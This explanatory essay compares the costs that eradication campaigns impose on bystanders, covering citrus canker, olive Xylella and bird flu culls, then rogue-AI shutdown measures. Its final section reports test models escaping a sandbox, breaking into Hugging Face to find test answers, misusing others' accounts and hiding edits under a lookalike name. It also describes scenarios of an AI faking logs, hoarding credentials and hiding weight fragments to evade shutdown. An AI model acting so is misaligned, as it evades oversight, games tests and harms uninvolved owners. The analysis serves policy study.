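Bronson was right about the storms, but the growers could also be right that the earlier lawsuits contributed, because a hurricane can only spread bacteria from trees that are already infected. If the delays had left four times as many diseased trees standing, the storms of 2004 would probably have started several times as many new outbreaks. The delays also made it more likely that a bad storm would hit before the campaign ended. If one hurricane season in five is bad enough to scatter canker across the state, two extra years of campaigning carry a 36 per cent chance of at least one such season.

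How much the lawsuits contributed depends on whether crews would otherwise have cleared the Miami area by the summer of 2004, and there is reason to doubt that they would have. Even without a court case, crews usually took two to four months to remove a tree after inspectors found it. The National Research Council lists early shortages of staff, vehicles and money among the causes of failure, along with legal battles, a few homeowners who refused entry, poor public relations and the storms. Brazil spent about $116 million over ten years removing infected trees and still has canker, so Florida might well have failed even with more cooperative homeowners.

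The participants mostly blamed the campaign's failure on other people or the weather. Bronson blamed the weather and insisted that the science was sound. Growers blamed both the weather and the homeowners, while Andrew Meyers, the homeowners' lawyer, blamed "shoddy science and bureaucratic incompetence". Compton, the department's spokesperson, said that the scientists behind the 1,900-foot rule had taken hurricanes into account but could not have foreseen two such seasons in a row. That defense is partly fair, but some hurricanes were to be expected in a Florida campaign that had already lasted nine years.

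The lawsuits probably made failure more likely, but they did not end the programme. Without the storms, the state would have entered 2006 with canker largely confined to three counties, a favourable court ruling and a united industry behind it. There might have been enough infected trees for the storms to spread the disease across Florida even if no one had sued.

### Living with canker

The inspection service APHIS published a draft of the Citrus Health Response Plan in March 2006. It set standards for growing, harvesting, processing and shipping healthy fruit, on the premise that canker was permanent. The state, the federal government and the industry ran the plan together, and it later became the national Citrus Health Response Program. It relied on good growing practice and on rules against shipping fruit from infected areas to other citrus regions, instead of on destroying exposed trees.

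Part of the harm officials had feared came from trade restrictions, which governments could relax. APHIS revised its rules for shipping Florida fruit in November 2007. By 2010 it had lifted the quarantine on the state's fresh fruit because it had found that commercial fruit was not an important means of spread. If officials had known this in 2000, the economic case for felling healthy trees would have been weaker, though growers would still have faced lower yields and the cost of spraying.

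It is hard to judge the cost of canker from the industry's later history, because citrus greening appeared in Florida in 2005. Milne and colleagues report that by 2020 greening had cut the state's citrus production by more than 80 per cent, and that the industry was unlikely to survive in its existing form. Greening would have destroyed much of the benefit of eradicating canker. Nobody could have been sure of that in 2000, but it illustrates a general weakness in the case for eradication. Owners lose their trees at once, while the benefit depends on what else happens to the industry over the following decades.

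### Puglia's olive trees

A similar dispute began in Puglia, the heel of Italy, in October 2013, when scientists identified the bacterium *Xylella fastidiosa* in dying olive trees. Small sap-sucking insects called spittlebugs carry it between trees. The local olive varieties are very susceptible, and many of the trees were centuries old.

The order of events is important here, because protests, prosecutions and a change of policy all came within about a year.

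| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2013 | Italy reports *Xylella* in the province of Lecce |
| April 2015 | Crews begin felling olive trees |
| 18 May 2015 | The European Commission requires the removal of all host plants within 100 metres of an infected one, but lets Italy choose containment in Lecce |
| 14 October 2015 | A regional court suspends felling for three weeks after 21 growers complain |
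| 18 December 2015 | Prosecutors in Lecce halt the felling |
| 12 May 2016 | The Commission extends the containment area to parts of Brindisi and Taranto provinces |
| 9 June 2016 | The EU's Court of Justice upholds the 100-metre rule |
| Late July 2016 | Prosecutors release the trees they had seized |

A circle of 100 metres' radius covers about three hectares, or some 300 olive trees at the usual density around Lecce. Scientific American's *Mistrust of Scientists Is Allowing the Xylella Bacterium to Kill Italy's Olive* describes officials marking condemned trees with red paint and forestry agents later arriving without warning, carrying chainsaws. Farmers insisted that many of the marked trees were healthy. Some activists hired lawyers and urged farmers to plant olive seedlings in the path of the felling, according to Scientific American's *Chain Saw Massacre Escalates Fight between Olive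 Farmers and Government*. Putinja's *Italian Court Orders Halt to Destruction of Olive Trees in Puglia* reports that the 21 growers who went to court in October wanted proof that *Xylella* had infected their trees.

Prosecutors put nine scientists and the official in charge of the emergency under investigation on suspicion of helping to spread the disease, and argued that the science was too uncertain to justify felling. "We are shocked," Donato Boscia, one of the scientists, said in Scientific American's *Italian Scientists under Investigation after Olive-Tree Deaths*. The doubts had some basis at the time. Italy later told the EU court that the European Food Safety Authority had settled whether *Xylella* was killing the trees only in March 2016. Granitto reports in *Charges Dropped Against Scientists in Lecce Xylella Case* that the case against the scientists and officials eventually collapsed.

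All this came too late to have caused the first retreat from eradication. When scientists first recorded the disease, it had already spread over 8,000 to 10,000 hectares with 800,000 to a million olive trees, and *Progress towards Sustainable Control of Xylella fastidiosa subsp. pauca in Olive Groves* says that eradication was already doubtful. The known infected area had almost tripled by December 2014, according to *Shape and rate of movement of the invasion front of Xylella fastidiosa*, four months before crews felled the first trees. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/789* described the bacterium as "already widely established" in Lecce and let Italy contain it there instead of eradicating it, seven months before the prosecutors stepped in.

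Under containment, crews had to fell infected trees near the northern edge of the zone and around certain protected sites, but they could leave healthy ones standing.

Resistance could have had more influence on the second retreat, in May 2016, when the Commission extended containment northwards. By then the prosecutors' order had been in force for more than four months. ANSA (2016) puts the number of seized trees at 2,223, a tiny share of the trees in the infected area, but a few thousand trees can matter a lot if they stand at the edge of an outbreak. But the Commission gave other reasons for the change. An audit in November 2015 had found that Italy was hardly surveying the area around Lecce, and by February 2016 inspectors had found outbreaks in many parts of Brindisi and Taranto. Much of this spread must have happened before the prosecutors acted.

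The doubling formula also suggests a limited effect. If the near-tripling of the known area reflected real growth, the outbreak was doubling every eight or nine months. At that rate, it would have less than doubled during a seven-month halt. This estimate is rough because inspectors were also discovering old infections, and because the insects spread the bacterium mainly from spring onwards, when the halt was still in force.

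There is better evidence that slow felling in general did harm. A Commission audit found that more than 90 per cent of the infections found in the 2016 survey were near trees that inspectors had found infected in 2015 and crews had been slow to remove. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 5 September 2019* (2019) cites this figure and adds that the insects can travel almost 100 metres in 12 days. But new infections usually appear near old ones even when crews work quickly, and some of these trees may have caught the disease before anyone could have felled their neighbours.

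Resistance caused only part of the delay. After inspectors found an infected tree, officials took around eight weeks to issue a felling order and notify the owner. Many owners had died or moved away from Puglia, and the authorities could not fell a tree until they had found someone to notify. Other owners objected. In September 2017, more than a year after the prosecutors had released the seized trees, 191 of the 886 infected trees found in a strip along the northern edge were still standing.

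The court ruled that Italy had broken EU law by leaving them there. But it rejected the Commission's request to infer from the spread of the disease that Italy had failed in its wider duties, because the spread might have had other causes. People make the same unsupported inference when they conclude that the lawsuits ended Florida's programme from the fact that it ended.

Owners of healthy trees lost their main legal argument in Puglia, as they had in Florida. In *La Commission peut obliger les États membres à enlever tous les végétaux* (2016), the Court of Justice held that removing apparently healthy plants near infected ones was a proportionate precaution. By then the Commission had stopped requiring such removals across most of the infected area. According to the Court's *Italy has failed to comply with its obligation to implement measures* (2019), it did so on the grounds that eradication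 had become impossible where the bacterium had been established for more than two years.

Containment has had mixed results. *Xylella* spread throughout Brindisi and Taranto after 2016, but in October 2026 the regional government reduced the buffer zones around Giovinazzo, Bisceglie and Minervino Murge, farther north (Stornaiolo, 2026, *Xylella, la strategia della Regione dà risultati*). Two weeks later, the number of infected olive trees in a new outbreak on the Gargano peninsula, in northern Puglia, passed 400. *More than 400 Olive Trees Infected as Xylella Outbreak Grows in Puglia* (DeAndreis, 2026) reports that researchers think the disease may have been there unnoticed for years and that eradication is far from certain.

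Italy still tries to eradicate the disease where it seems to have only just arrived. In the summer of 2026, inspectors found seven infected olive trees at Taurianova in Calabria, the first outbreak of subspecies *pauca* outside Puglia. *Xylella Outbreak Confirmed in Calabria, First Pauca Strain Outside Puglia* (DeAndreis, 2026) reports that the region has adopted an eradication plan. If those seven trees are most of the outbreak, eradication has a far better chance in Calabria than it had in Lecce in 2013, but a few owners who refuse to cooperate could also reduce that chance far more than they could have in Lecce.

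## Bird flu culls when the virus keeps returning

Italian officials may yet eradicate *Xylella* from Calabria, because the nearest known source is in another region. Poultry vets can't expect to do the same with bird flu, because wild ducks, geese and gulls carry the virus across continents and nobody can cull or vaccinate them all. These birds can infect a farm again soon after it restocks. One of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions for eradication is that no infection comes in from outside, but wild birds bring bird flu in every winter.

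### Infection from outside

Between August 2025 and late February 2026, European authorities recorded 5,266 cases in wild birds and 681 outbreaks on farms, according to *Actualités sanitaires* (2026), a bulletin from the French regional agriculture office DRAAF Pays de la Loire. The true number of wild cases must be far higher, because officials usually learn of a case only when someone finds a dead bird and has it tested. In the United States, APHIS's *Confirmations of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza in Commercial and Backyard Flocks* reports that detections rise each autumn and spring, as wild birds migrate.

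Suppose that wild birds infect i farms a year, and that each infected farm infects R others on average. As long as R is below 1, the number of farms that catch the virus in a year is

i / (1 − R).

If wild birds infect 40 farms and each infected farm infects 0.9 others on average (R = 0.9), a total of 400 farms are infected. Faster culling that lowers R to 0.5 cuts the total to 80. Even if no farm infected another, there would still be 40 outbreaks, and probably about as many the next year. Officials fighting citrus canker or foot-and-mouth needed to hold R below 1 only until the last infection was gone. Holding R below 1 also reduces outbreaks on poultry farms, but officials have to keep doing it because wild birds keep bringing the virus back.

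By the same formula, wild birds directly cause a share 1 − R of all outbreaks. In *Surge in HPAI infections attributed to wild-bird spillover* (2026), Nolen reports that the US Department of Agriculture attributed a resurgence of bird flu on commercial farms largely to migrating wild birds. If "largely" means more than half, each infected farm was infecting fewer than 0.5 others on average, and perfect control of spread between farms would have prevented less than half of the outbreaks.

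Spread between farms played a larger part in France. Marie Laborde, deputy director of the French foie gras producers' association, counted 121 outbreaks in the 2025–26 season and more than 40 introductions from wild birds, according to The Poultry Site's *Bird flu vaccination gains ground worldwide, WEO meeting hears* (2026). On her figures, up to two-thirds of the infected farms caught the virus from other farms. Such estimates are never exact, because wild ducks infecting two neighbouring farms leave much the same evidence as one farm infecting the other.

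American poultry farms now have a second outside source of the virus, dairy cattle. In November 2026 Oregon became the 22nd state with an infected dairy herd, and neighbouring Washington had recorded 43 outbreaks in little more than a month, according to Avian Flu Diary's *Oregon ODA Reports Its First Outbreak of HPAI H5 In Dairy Cattle* (2026). Most infected cows recover, so farmers do not cull the herd, and cows can pass the virus to poultry nearby. In October a flock of 1.3 million hens in Stanislaus County, California, tested positive. Hogvet51's blog post *NVSL Confirms H5N1 in 1.3 Million Bird Layer Flock* (2026) suggested that the same flock had probably caught the virus from dairy cattle in 2024. If cows were the source again, killing the hens a second time did not remove it.

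### How a cull works

A cull usually begins when a farmer finds more dead birds than normal and sends samples to a laboratory. If the samples contain the virus, officials quarantine the farm and restrict the movement of poultry around it. *Okeechobee egg producing facility tests positive for bird flu* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after an egg farm in Okeechobee County, Florida, tested positive in November 2026, the quarantine covered the whole county and part of a neighboring one.

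Crews then kill every bird on the site, commonly with carbon dioxide or a suffocating foam. American officials aim to finish within a day or two, though a farm with more than a million hens can take longer. The crews compost, bury or burn the carcasses or send them to a rendering plant. They also clean and disinfect the sheds. The owner can restock once tests find no virus left. Hens start to lay at about 18 weeks, so a farm that restocks with chicks waits another four months for its first eggs.

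The Florida farm belongs to Cal-Maine Foods, a large egg company. Zimmerman (2026), in *Cal-Maine halts egg production at Florida plant after bird flu outbreak*, puts the cull there at 1.4 million laying hens and 360,000 younger birds. Many probably looked healthy, but officials kill such birds because the flock shares air, feed and workers, so many are probably already incubating the virus. Hogvet51 points out that a flock that size gives off huge amounts of virus even before anyone diagnoses the infection.

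An opinion article, STAT's *We know how to prevent bird flu. So why aren't we?*, objects that most of the birds lost in America were culled rather than killed by flu. Worldwide, governments and farmers culled 448 million poultry between 2005 and April 2023, while the disease killed about 31 million poultry and wild birds, according to *Investigating the role of environmental factors*. But this ratio of 14 to one is poor evidence that culls kill birds needlessly, because most chickens in an infected shed would have died within days, and the sooner a crew arrives, the more of those deaths are recorded as culls.

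The objection is stronger for birds in separate sheds on the same farm. *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (Antognoli, 2026), a presentation by a Department of Agriculture vet, lists workers moving between sheds among the risk factors for infection on egg farms. Where workers do this, it makes sense to treat the whole farm as one flock. A company that could show it kept separate crews and equipment for each shed would have a fair case for sparing the birds in some sheds, although officials would have to rely on its account of what happened before the first bird died.

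### The American toll

American farms lost 212 million birds in outbreaks on 1,005 commercial sites from February 2022 to 9 April 2026, by Antognoli's count. They lost 21 million of those in the last 90 days, or about seven million a month, up from an average of about four million a month before that. The virus returned in the autumn. Adding only the two farms in California and Florida brings the total to about 215 million.

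The Cattle Site's *Bird flu surges in US poultry as wild migration spreads virus* reports that outbreaks had also hit around 1,190 backyard flocks by the end of March. It estimates that laying hens make up about three-quarters of all losses, which would be about 155 million birds in four years. The US keeps about 378 million laying hens at a time, so roughly one in ten has died in an outbreak or a cull each year.

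Companies that raise chickens for meat produce more than nine billion birds a year. Even if every lost bird that wasn't a laying hen had been a meat chicken, they would have lost only about one bird in 700. The virus therefore threatens the livelihoods of egg producers far more than those of most meat producers, which affects what each group wants the government to do.

The size of American farms also adds to the toll. An average commercial outbreak in the United States leads to the loss of about 210,000 birds. In the last three months of 2025, Europe reported 368 outbreaks in poultry and lost 11 million birds, or about 30,000 per outbreak, according to *Regulatory Implications and Control Measures*, a review of European livestock policy. When a wild duck infects an American farm, about seven times as many birds are therefore lost on average as when one infects a European farm, even if the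 virus spreads no further.

### How the virus settled in Egypt and Indonesia

H5N1 began spreading widely in Asian poultry in late 2003. Indonesia reported it in early 2004 and Egypt in February 2006. Both governments at first tried to stamp it out, but the virus became endemic in their poultry. It could persist in farms, yards and markets without wild birds, so wild birds were not the main obstacle.

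Millions of households in both countries kept a few birds in a yard or on a roof, with no fence and no records. Traders bought from many such flocks and mixed the birds at live markets, and unsold birds could carry the virus home. Indonesia had recently handed much of its veterinary work to district governments, so the ministry in Jakarta could not simply order a cull. Payment for culled birds was often low, late or missing, which gave families good reason to hide their chickens or sell them quickly.

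When owners fail to report infected flocks on this scale, a cull can fail even if nobody openly refuses it. Suppose that each infected flock would infect two others without control (R = 2), and that officials hear of one infected flock in six, as they did in the Malian villages that Molia and colleagues visited. Even if crews killed every reported flock before it infected any other, R would fall only to about 1.7. To bring R below 1, they would have to kill more than half of the infected flocks before those flocks spread the virus.

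Not all of this failure to report was resistance, since some owners in the reporting surveys saw nothing unusual in dead chickens or did not know whom to tell. Even if everyone had reported promptly, there would have been too few vets to answer the calls.

Like Egypt and Indonesia, Thailand had many backyard flocks and live markets. It destroyed tens of millions of birds, sent large numbers of village volunteers from house to house to look for sick ones, and then reported no outbreaks for years after 2008. Thai owners had many of the same reasons as Indonesian owners to hide their birds, so the strength of the veterinary service probably mattered more than the owners' attitudes. Concealment made matters worse in Egypt and Indonesia, but it was partly a result of their weak veterinary services.

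Both countries turned to vaccination. *Protective Efficacy Evaluation of Various Inactivated Vaccines* reports that the virus has remained endemic in Egypt since February 2006 despite intensive routine vaccination. Egypt vaccinated because it had already failed to eradicate the virus, which weakens the case of opponents of vaccination who might cite Egypt as a warning. *Highly pathogenic avian influenza management policy in domestic poultry* notes that the countries that vaccinated poultry on a large scale were mostly those that already struggled to detect the disease early and cull promptly.

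Small flocks are also hard to keep vaccinated. Suppose R is 3 without vaccination, and a team gives every bird in a village a perfect vaccine. If families eat or sell half the birds over the next four months and raise new chicks in their place, only half the village's birds will be immune, and R will rise to 1.5. The team would have to return to every household every few months for as long as the virus was circulating.

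In late 2021, migrating waterfowl brought a new strain of H5N1 to Egypt, where it now circulates alongside older strains. Even if Egypt had eliminated the virus by then, it would have had to start again.

### France's vaccinated ducks

France had far better conditions for vaccination, because it had registered farms, enough vets and one species that spread much of the virus. It recorded 1,374 poultry outbreaks in 2021–22 and 396 the next season. In October 2023 it made vaccination compulsory for ducks on farms that keep more than 250. The ducks get doses at 10 and 28 days old, and a third at 56 days in high-risk areas and in winter. The French Ministry of Agriculture's *Official Vaccination Plan* (2025) explains that vaccinating only after an outbreak begins would be impractical, because immunity takes time to develop.

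France had 10 outbreaks in 2023–24, the first season of vaccination. *Promising Effects of Duck Vaccination against Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza, France, 2023–2024* (Guinat, Fourtune and colleagues, 2025) estimates that there would have been 487 without vaccination, with a range of 314 to 756. The estimate is based on the number of infected wild birds in Norway, Sweden and Finland in the month before the first French outbreak, which was the foreign figure that best tracked the number of French outbreaks from 2016 to 2023. The same method gave roughly the right number for other badly affected European countries, which were not vaccinating.

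The researchers fitted their model to only seven seasons and chose its predictor from many candidates, so the exact percentage prevented is somewhat uncertain. But a fall from hundreds of outbreaks to 10 is hard to explain without the vaccine, especially since wild birds brought the virus into French poultry about as often as in earlier waves. The vaccine seems to have worked by keeping each introduction from spreading. Béatrice Grasland, a virologist at the French food safety agency, says in Poultry World's *Avian influenza vaccination doesn’t fully protect French ducks* that vaccinated ducks can still catch the virus but shed less, which is consistent with this.

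The winter of 2025–26 was a harder test. Besides the 121 outbreaks, Laborde reported the loss of 1.7 million birds. Santé publique France (2026), the national public health agency, counted 157 farm outbreaks by the end of May. The reinfection formula suggests that this was not a serious setback, even though the previous season had only 10 outbreaks.

| Season | Introductions from wild birds | Outbreaks | R implied |
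|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | About 4 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 2025–26 | More than 40 | 121 | At most 0.67 |

If these counts are about right, the virus spread between farms only slightly more easily than in the first season, and most of the increase came from the tenfold rise in introductions. The comparison is rough because investigators may have missed some introductions in both years, and many of the infected farms kept birds other than ducks.

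Laborde said that regions without vaccinated birds had about as many outbreaks as in past crisis years. In vaccinated regions, officials killed only the birds on infected sites and no longer culled the healthy flocks around them. She represents an industry that depends on the programme, and the regions may also differ in the kinds of poultry they keep. Still, for a farmer with healthy ducks near an outbreak, the end of the wider cull may be the vaccine's greatest benefit.

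### Culling, vaccinating or letting the virus run

Trade is the main obstacle to vaccination elsewhere. As with foot-and-mouth, importers fear that vaccinated animals may carry the virus without looking ill. Before accepting French duck meat, Britain sent auditors to check that France could detect such infections, as Defra's *Audit report implementation of HPAI vaccination for commercial ducks in France* describes. Other countries restricted imports, according to EASVO, an association of European government vets.

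Testing can reduce the danger. In a simulation in *Surveillance Strategy in Duck Flocks Vaccinated against Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Virus* (Planchand, Vergne and colleagues, 2025), weekly tests on dead ducks detected about 90 per cent of infected flocks. Monthly tests on live ducks were the slowest method and missed the most. An importer might reasonably accept a one-in-ten chance of missing an infected flock, especially as unvaccinated flocks can also ship birds before anyone notices the disease. But a foreign government can still keep a ban that also protects its own farmers, however good the testing is.

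Some shoppers are also wary of vaccination. When France began vaccinating ducks, one farmer in the south-west told AFP that customers had phoned to refuse meat from vaccinated birds (PTV News' *France to vaccinate millions of ducks against bird flu*).

The United States had not approved poultry vaccination by April 2026. Antognoli says that officials were considering it for laying hens and turkeys, starting with a phased pilot, but worried about trade and how well the vaccine would protect birds. An export ban would badly hurt companies that raise chickens for meat, since they export much of it. These companies have lost few birds to the virus and would gain little from a vaccine for hens. As with garden owners and citrus growers in Florida, who needed different cull zones, no single policy is best for both these companies and the farms that would use the vaccine.

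Brooke Rollins, the agriculture secretary, has instead focused on keeping wild birds out of farms, compensating and restocking infected farms faster, easing regulations, importing eggs and funding vaccine research. In November 2026 her department awarded almost $2 million to a Louisiana team developing a poultry vaccine, according to High Plains Journal's *LSU Vet Med researcher awarded nearly $2 million grant* (2026). *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds* (Hassanein, 2026) reports that state officials were meanwhile urging the federal government to prioritize approving vaccines for dairy cows. Culling remains the policy for infected poultry.

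A third proposal is to stop culling and let the virus spread through a flock, so that farmers can keep and breed from the survivors. Robert Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, suggested this in March 2025, and the owners of the ostriches at Edgewood made a similar case for their birds. The proposal has some merit for species that often survive infection, such as ostriches and many ducks, but chickens rarely do. If 1 per cent of a million hens lived, the farmer would have 10,000 birds, some of them alive only because they had escaped infection. Those hens would not pass resistance on to other flocks, because egg companies buy their hens from specialist breeders instead of raising chicks from laying hens.

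Virologists objected that a million infected hens would shed enormous amounts of virus, giving it more chances to mutate and to infect workers and other farms. R would rise, and if it exceeded 1, the virus would spread until it ran short of flocks. CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) counts 75 human infections in the United States since 2024, three of them fatal. The agency has found no spread from person to person and rates the current public risk as low.

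Critics of culling are right that it will not rid a country of bird flu while wild birds carry the virus. But a cull that prevents several further outbreaks may well be worth its cost. Defenders of culling have to show that culls do this year after year, and that vaccination could not do it more cheaply.

### Asking the same owners again

Because bird flu keeps returning, poultry farmers have less reason than other livestock farmers to hope that they will have to give up healthy animals only once. At a risk of 10 per cent a year, about the average for American laying hens, a farm has a 65 per cent chance of at least one outbreak in ten years and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. Thierry Dezes, a duck farmer in south-west France, told AFP in 2023 that he had been through four culls since 2016. He was about to vaccinate 5,000 ducklings and said that it "has to work".

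Farmers' trust may be harder to keep when the virus keeps returning than in a campaign that ends. In the citrus greening model of Milne and colleagues, growers abandoned joint spraying when their trees fell ill despite it. With bird flu, farms go on catching the virus however well everyone cooperates, so a government that promises to eliminate it will seem to fail every winter. It would do better to promise fewer outbreaks, but that is harder to prove to a farmer, because he can see the culls on his own land but needs a model like Guinat's to estimate how many were avoided.

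Taxpayers and shoppers also have to keep supporting the policy, and their interest varies with the price of eggs. American egg prices reached record highs as outbreaks shrank flocks, and bird flu became a national political issue. Culling may not explain the whole rise. Proposed antitrust settlements include allegations that three producers coordinated bids in ways that influenced wholesale prices, according to Ag Information Network's *DOJ Settlement Puts Egg Prices Back in the Spotlight* (2026). By June 2026 farmers had rebuilt their flocks and prices had fallen sharply, as The Poultry Site's *US egg prices fall sharply as flock rebuilds after HPAI losses* (2026) reports. The industry had too many eggs in November, when Cal-Maine had to kill 1.76 million birds. STAT's article criticizes how cheap eggs have muted the debate, even though the virus is as dangerous to farms as before.

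In France, the success of vaccination may have made it harder to fund. aviNews, a trade publication, puts the cost of a campaign at €105 million and the losses of 2021–22 at €1.4 billion, so a yearly campaign would pay for itself if it prevented one such crisis every 13 years. According to Poultry World's *France* (2025), the state paid 85 per cent of the vaccine bill in the first year, 70 per cent in the second and 40 per cent in the third. Farmers' share rose from 15 to 60 per cent while outbreaks were rare. Producers protested that a 70 per cent state share was vital, but the cut took effect in October 2025. That winter, wild birds brought the virus back more than 40 times.

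## What fighting a rogue AI would cost uninvolved owners

A rogue AI could keep coming back, as bird flu does, if it left copies of itself on computers that nobody checked. No government has yet had to fight one, so estimates of the cost to bystanders have to rely on smaller incidents, researchers' proposals and a bill in the US Congress.

### What a rogue AI would run on

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses "loss of control" only for cases in which an AI runs outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, applies the term more broadly to any failure of human oversight that could lead to catastrophe.

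The core of an AI model is a large file of numbers called its weights. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run many copies of the model at once. To eradicate a rogue AI, a government would have to remove every running or stored copy. Here, an infected host is a computer that runs the AI or stores its weights. An exposed host is one that the AI could have reached, perhaps with a stolen password.

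The obvious hosts for a rogue AI are data centres with thousands of specialised chips, but running a model takes far less computing power than training it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, points out that the sites able to run a rogue AI are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than those able to produce one. They include company-owned servers and machines rented from cloud providers. When a rented machine is switched off, the customer loses its work and the provider loses its fees.

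Few home computers could run a leading model, but many could store part of one. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Split among 300 computers, that is about 3.3 gigabytes each, roughly the size of a film. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that hides such pieces on home devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the AI when it finds reports that officials are relaxing their emergency measures. He concedes that an AI spread over so many devices might run extremely slowly.

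### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had turned off some of their safeguards and confined them to an isolated network. According to OpenAI (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the program they used to install software and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

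Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a malicious dataset that made one of the company's machines run the attackers' code. From there, the agents stole credentials and spread to several groups of internal machines over a weekend.

The agents also used other people's property. Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that they used a service that let anyone on the internet run code, published by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company in New York. Modal says the code ran inside that customer's container and affected no other customer. OpenAI says its models also used exposed login details to enter four accounts on four services. The models sent traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read the other two.

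In a separate incident, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers* (Moody, 2026) reports that from 26 May the agents made some edits under a name that looked the same as an administrator's but contained a Cyrillic letter.

Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion itself, without knowing whose AI was behind it. Its staff fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI found the evidence in its own logs only on the weekend of 18 July, about nine days after the escape attempt began. It contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and later shut down the unreleased model that had taken part.

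The bystanders seem to have lost little. Hugging Face lost staff time and the secrecy of some internal data, but found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. It advised its users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords, and to check their accounts for odd activity. That might take each user ten minutes. If a million users did it, the total would be about 80 years of full-time work. Each user would still lose little, whereas each exposed owner in Florida lost a tree.

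This was a mild case, however. Both companies describe stolen data and credentials, and neither mentions copied weights. OpenAI could therefore still turn the model off, and the incident does not meet Gruetzemacher's definition. The agents were also looking for answers to a test and had no evident plan to survive. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

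The delay in identifying the source would matter more in a worse incident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis exercise that RAND ran four times, in which players advised the American president on a global cyberattack. The players learn only after about a week of game time that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. During such a week, officials would not know which computers to treat as exposed, and bystanders would not know whom to ask for compensation.

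### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses to a hostile AI into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. The last column below follows from what each measure would turn off.

| Class | Measures against a hostile AI | Uninvolved owners who lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems, up to a whole data centre | Owners of infected machines and other customers of the same data centre |
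| 1 | Closing groups of data centres; dividing or disconnecting networks; disabling robots | Businesses and households that depend on them |
| 2 | Shutting down power and production | Nearly everyone |

How long the losses last depends partly on the kind of incident. Some failures would be accidental, such as when many AI systems react to one another faster than people can follow. For these, Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers, designed to reset quickly, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash. Each measure against a hostile AI would stay in force until officials had verified that the threat was gone.

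### Cleaning and wiping computers

The narrowest measure is to clean the computers known to be infected. Technicians shut each one down, erase it and reinstall its software, as Hugging Face did. A computer, unlike a tree or a cow, survives the treatment, and a good backup can restore its contents. The owner loses the use of it for hours or days, and any data added since the last clean backup.

That second loss grows the longer the infection stays hidden. A shop that backs up its records every night loses at most a day's sales data if it notices the intrusion at once. If the AI has been inside for three weeks, the last backup that is certainly clean is three weeks old. Staff might rescue newer records by checking them separately, but that takes time too.

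Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a firm adapts a powerful model for commercial hacking, and over several weeks the model gains access to a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual. It also creates so many extra credentials that nobody has a full list of the systems it can enter. Technicians could clean every machine they knew about and still not know whether the model had access to others.

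Officials might then want to wipe machines that show no sign of infection, possibly millions of them. Suppose that an AI has hidden 1,000 pieces of itself among ten million home computers, one piece on each, and can rebuild itself from any 300 of them. (Cloud companies store files in a similar way so that the files survive the loss of some disks.) If officials cannot tell which computers hold a piece, they would have to wipe more than 70 per cent of the computers, or over seven million, to leave fewer than 300 pieces. They would wipe about 10,000 healthy computers for each infected one. In the Palm Bay outbreak, Florida's crews felled roughly 245 trees for each diseased one.

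If each of the 1,000 computers held a complete copy instead, wiping 99.9 per cent of all ten million would still leave one copy on average.

Better detection would spare almost all these owners in the first case. A scanner that recognised four out of five pieces would leave only 200, too few to rebuild the AI, so technicians would not have to wipe any healthy machines. The same scanner would leave 200 working copies if the AI had spread as complete copies. An AI could also encrypt the pieces to make them harder to recognise, so nobody can assume a scanner would be this good.

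A household whose computer was wiped would lose any photographs and documents stored nowhere else, and would probably spend a day reinstalling everything. People with backups would lose much less, unless officials insisted on wiping the backups too. Officials might have to, since a backup disk can hold a dormant piece of the AI as easily as the computer can.

### Closing data centres

A developer can switch off its own model, but every paying customer then loses access for as long as the shutdown lasts, and copies on other people's machines keep running. To stop those copies, someone has to close the data centres they run in.

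The firm in Colgan and colleagues' scenario leases space in a colocation data centre, a building where many companies keep their servers. Closing the building would cut off all of them. Tenants with a second site might be offline for only a few minutes, but the others would be offline until the building reopened. If officials knew which machines the AI was using and could show that it had not reached the rest, they could disconnect only those machines and spare the other tenants. Officials face the same choice on an egg farm when one shed is infected and the others may not be.

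Gruetzemacher doubts that officials would often have to close just two or three data centres, because he expects an incident too big for one building to involve many copies of the AI in many places. Officials would then have to close whole cloud regions, which are clusters of data centres that each serve part of a country. Thousands of businesses that had never heard of the AI could lose their websites, payroll and stock records.

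Cutting the power to shut down a data centre might mostly harm other people. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If a utility had to black out a district to disconnect one building, homes and shops without generators would lose power immediately, while the data centre kept running.

### Disconnecting networks and regions

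Disconnecting a data centre from the internet does not cut off its neighbours' electricity. But according to Colgan and colleagues, officials would have to reach many private companies to block every path in and out, and one missed path could defeat the effort.

Disconnecting a region or a country would affect everyone who pays, orders, works or calls for help online. Gruetzemacher warns that a disruption lasting days could cause severe shocks to supply chains, which depend on digital systems. Disconnection would also leave copies of the AI running on machines inside the area. Gruetzemacher accepts that a partial shutdown would hinder a rogue AI, but thinks it would probably keep spreading elsewhere.

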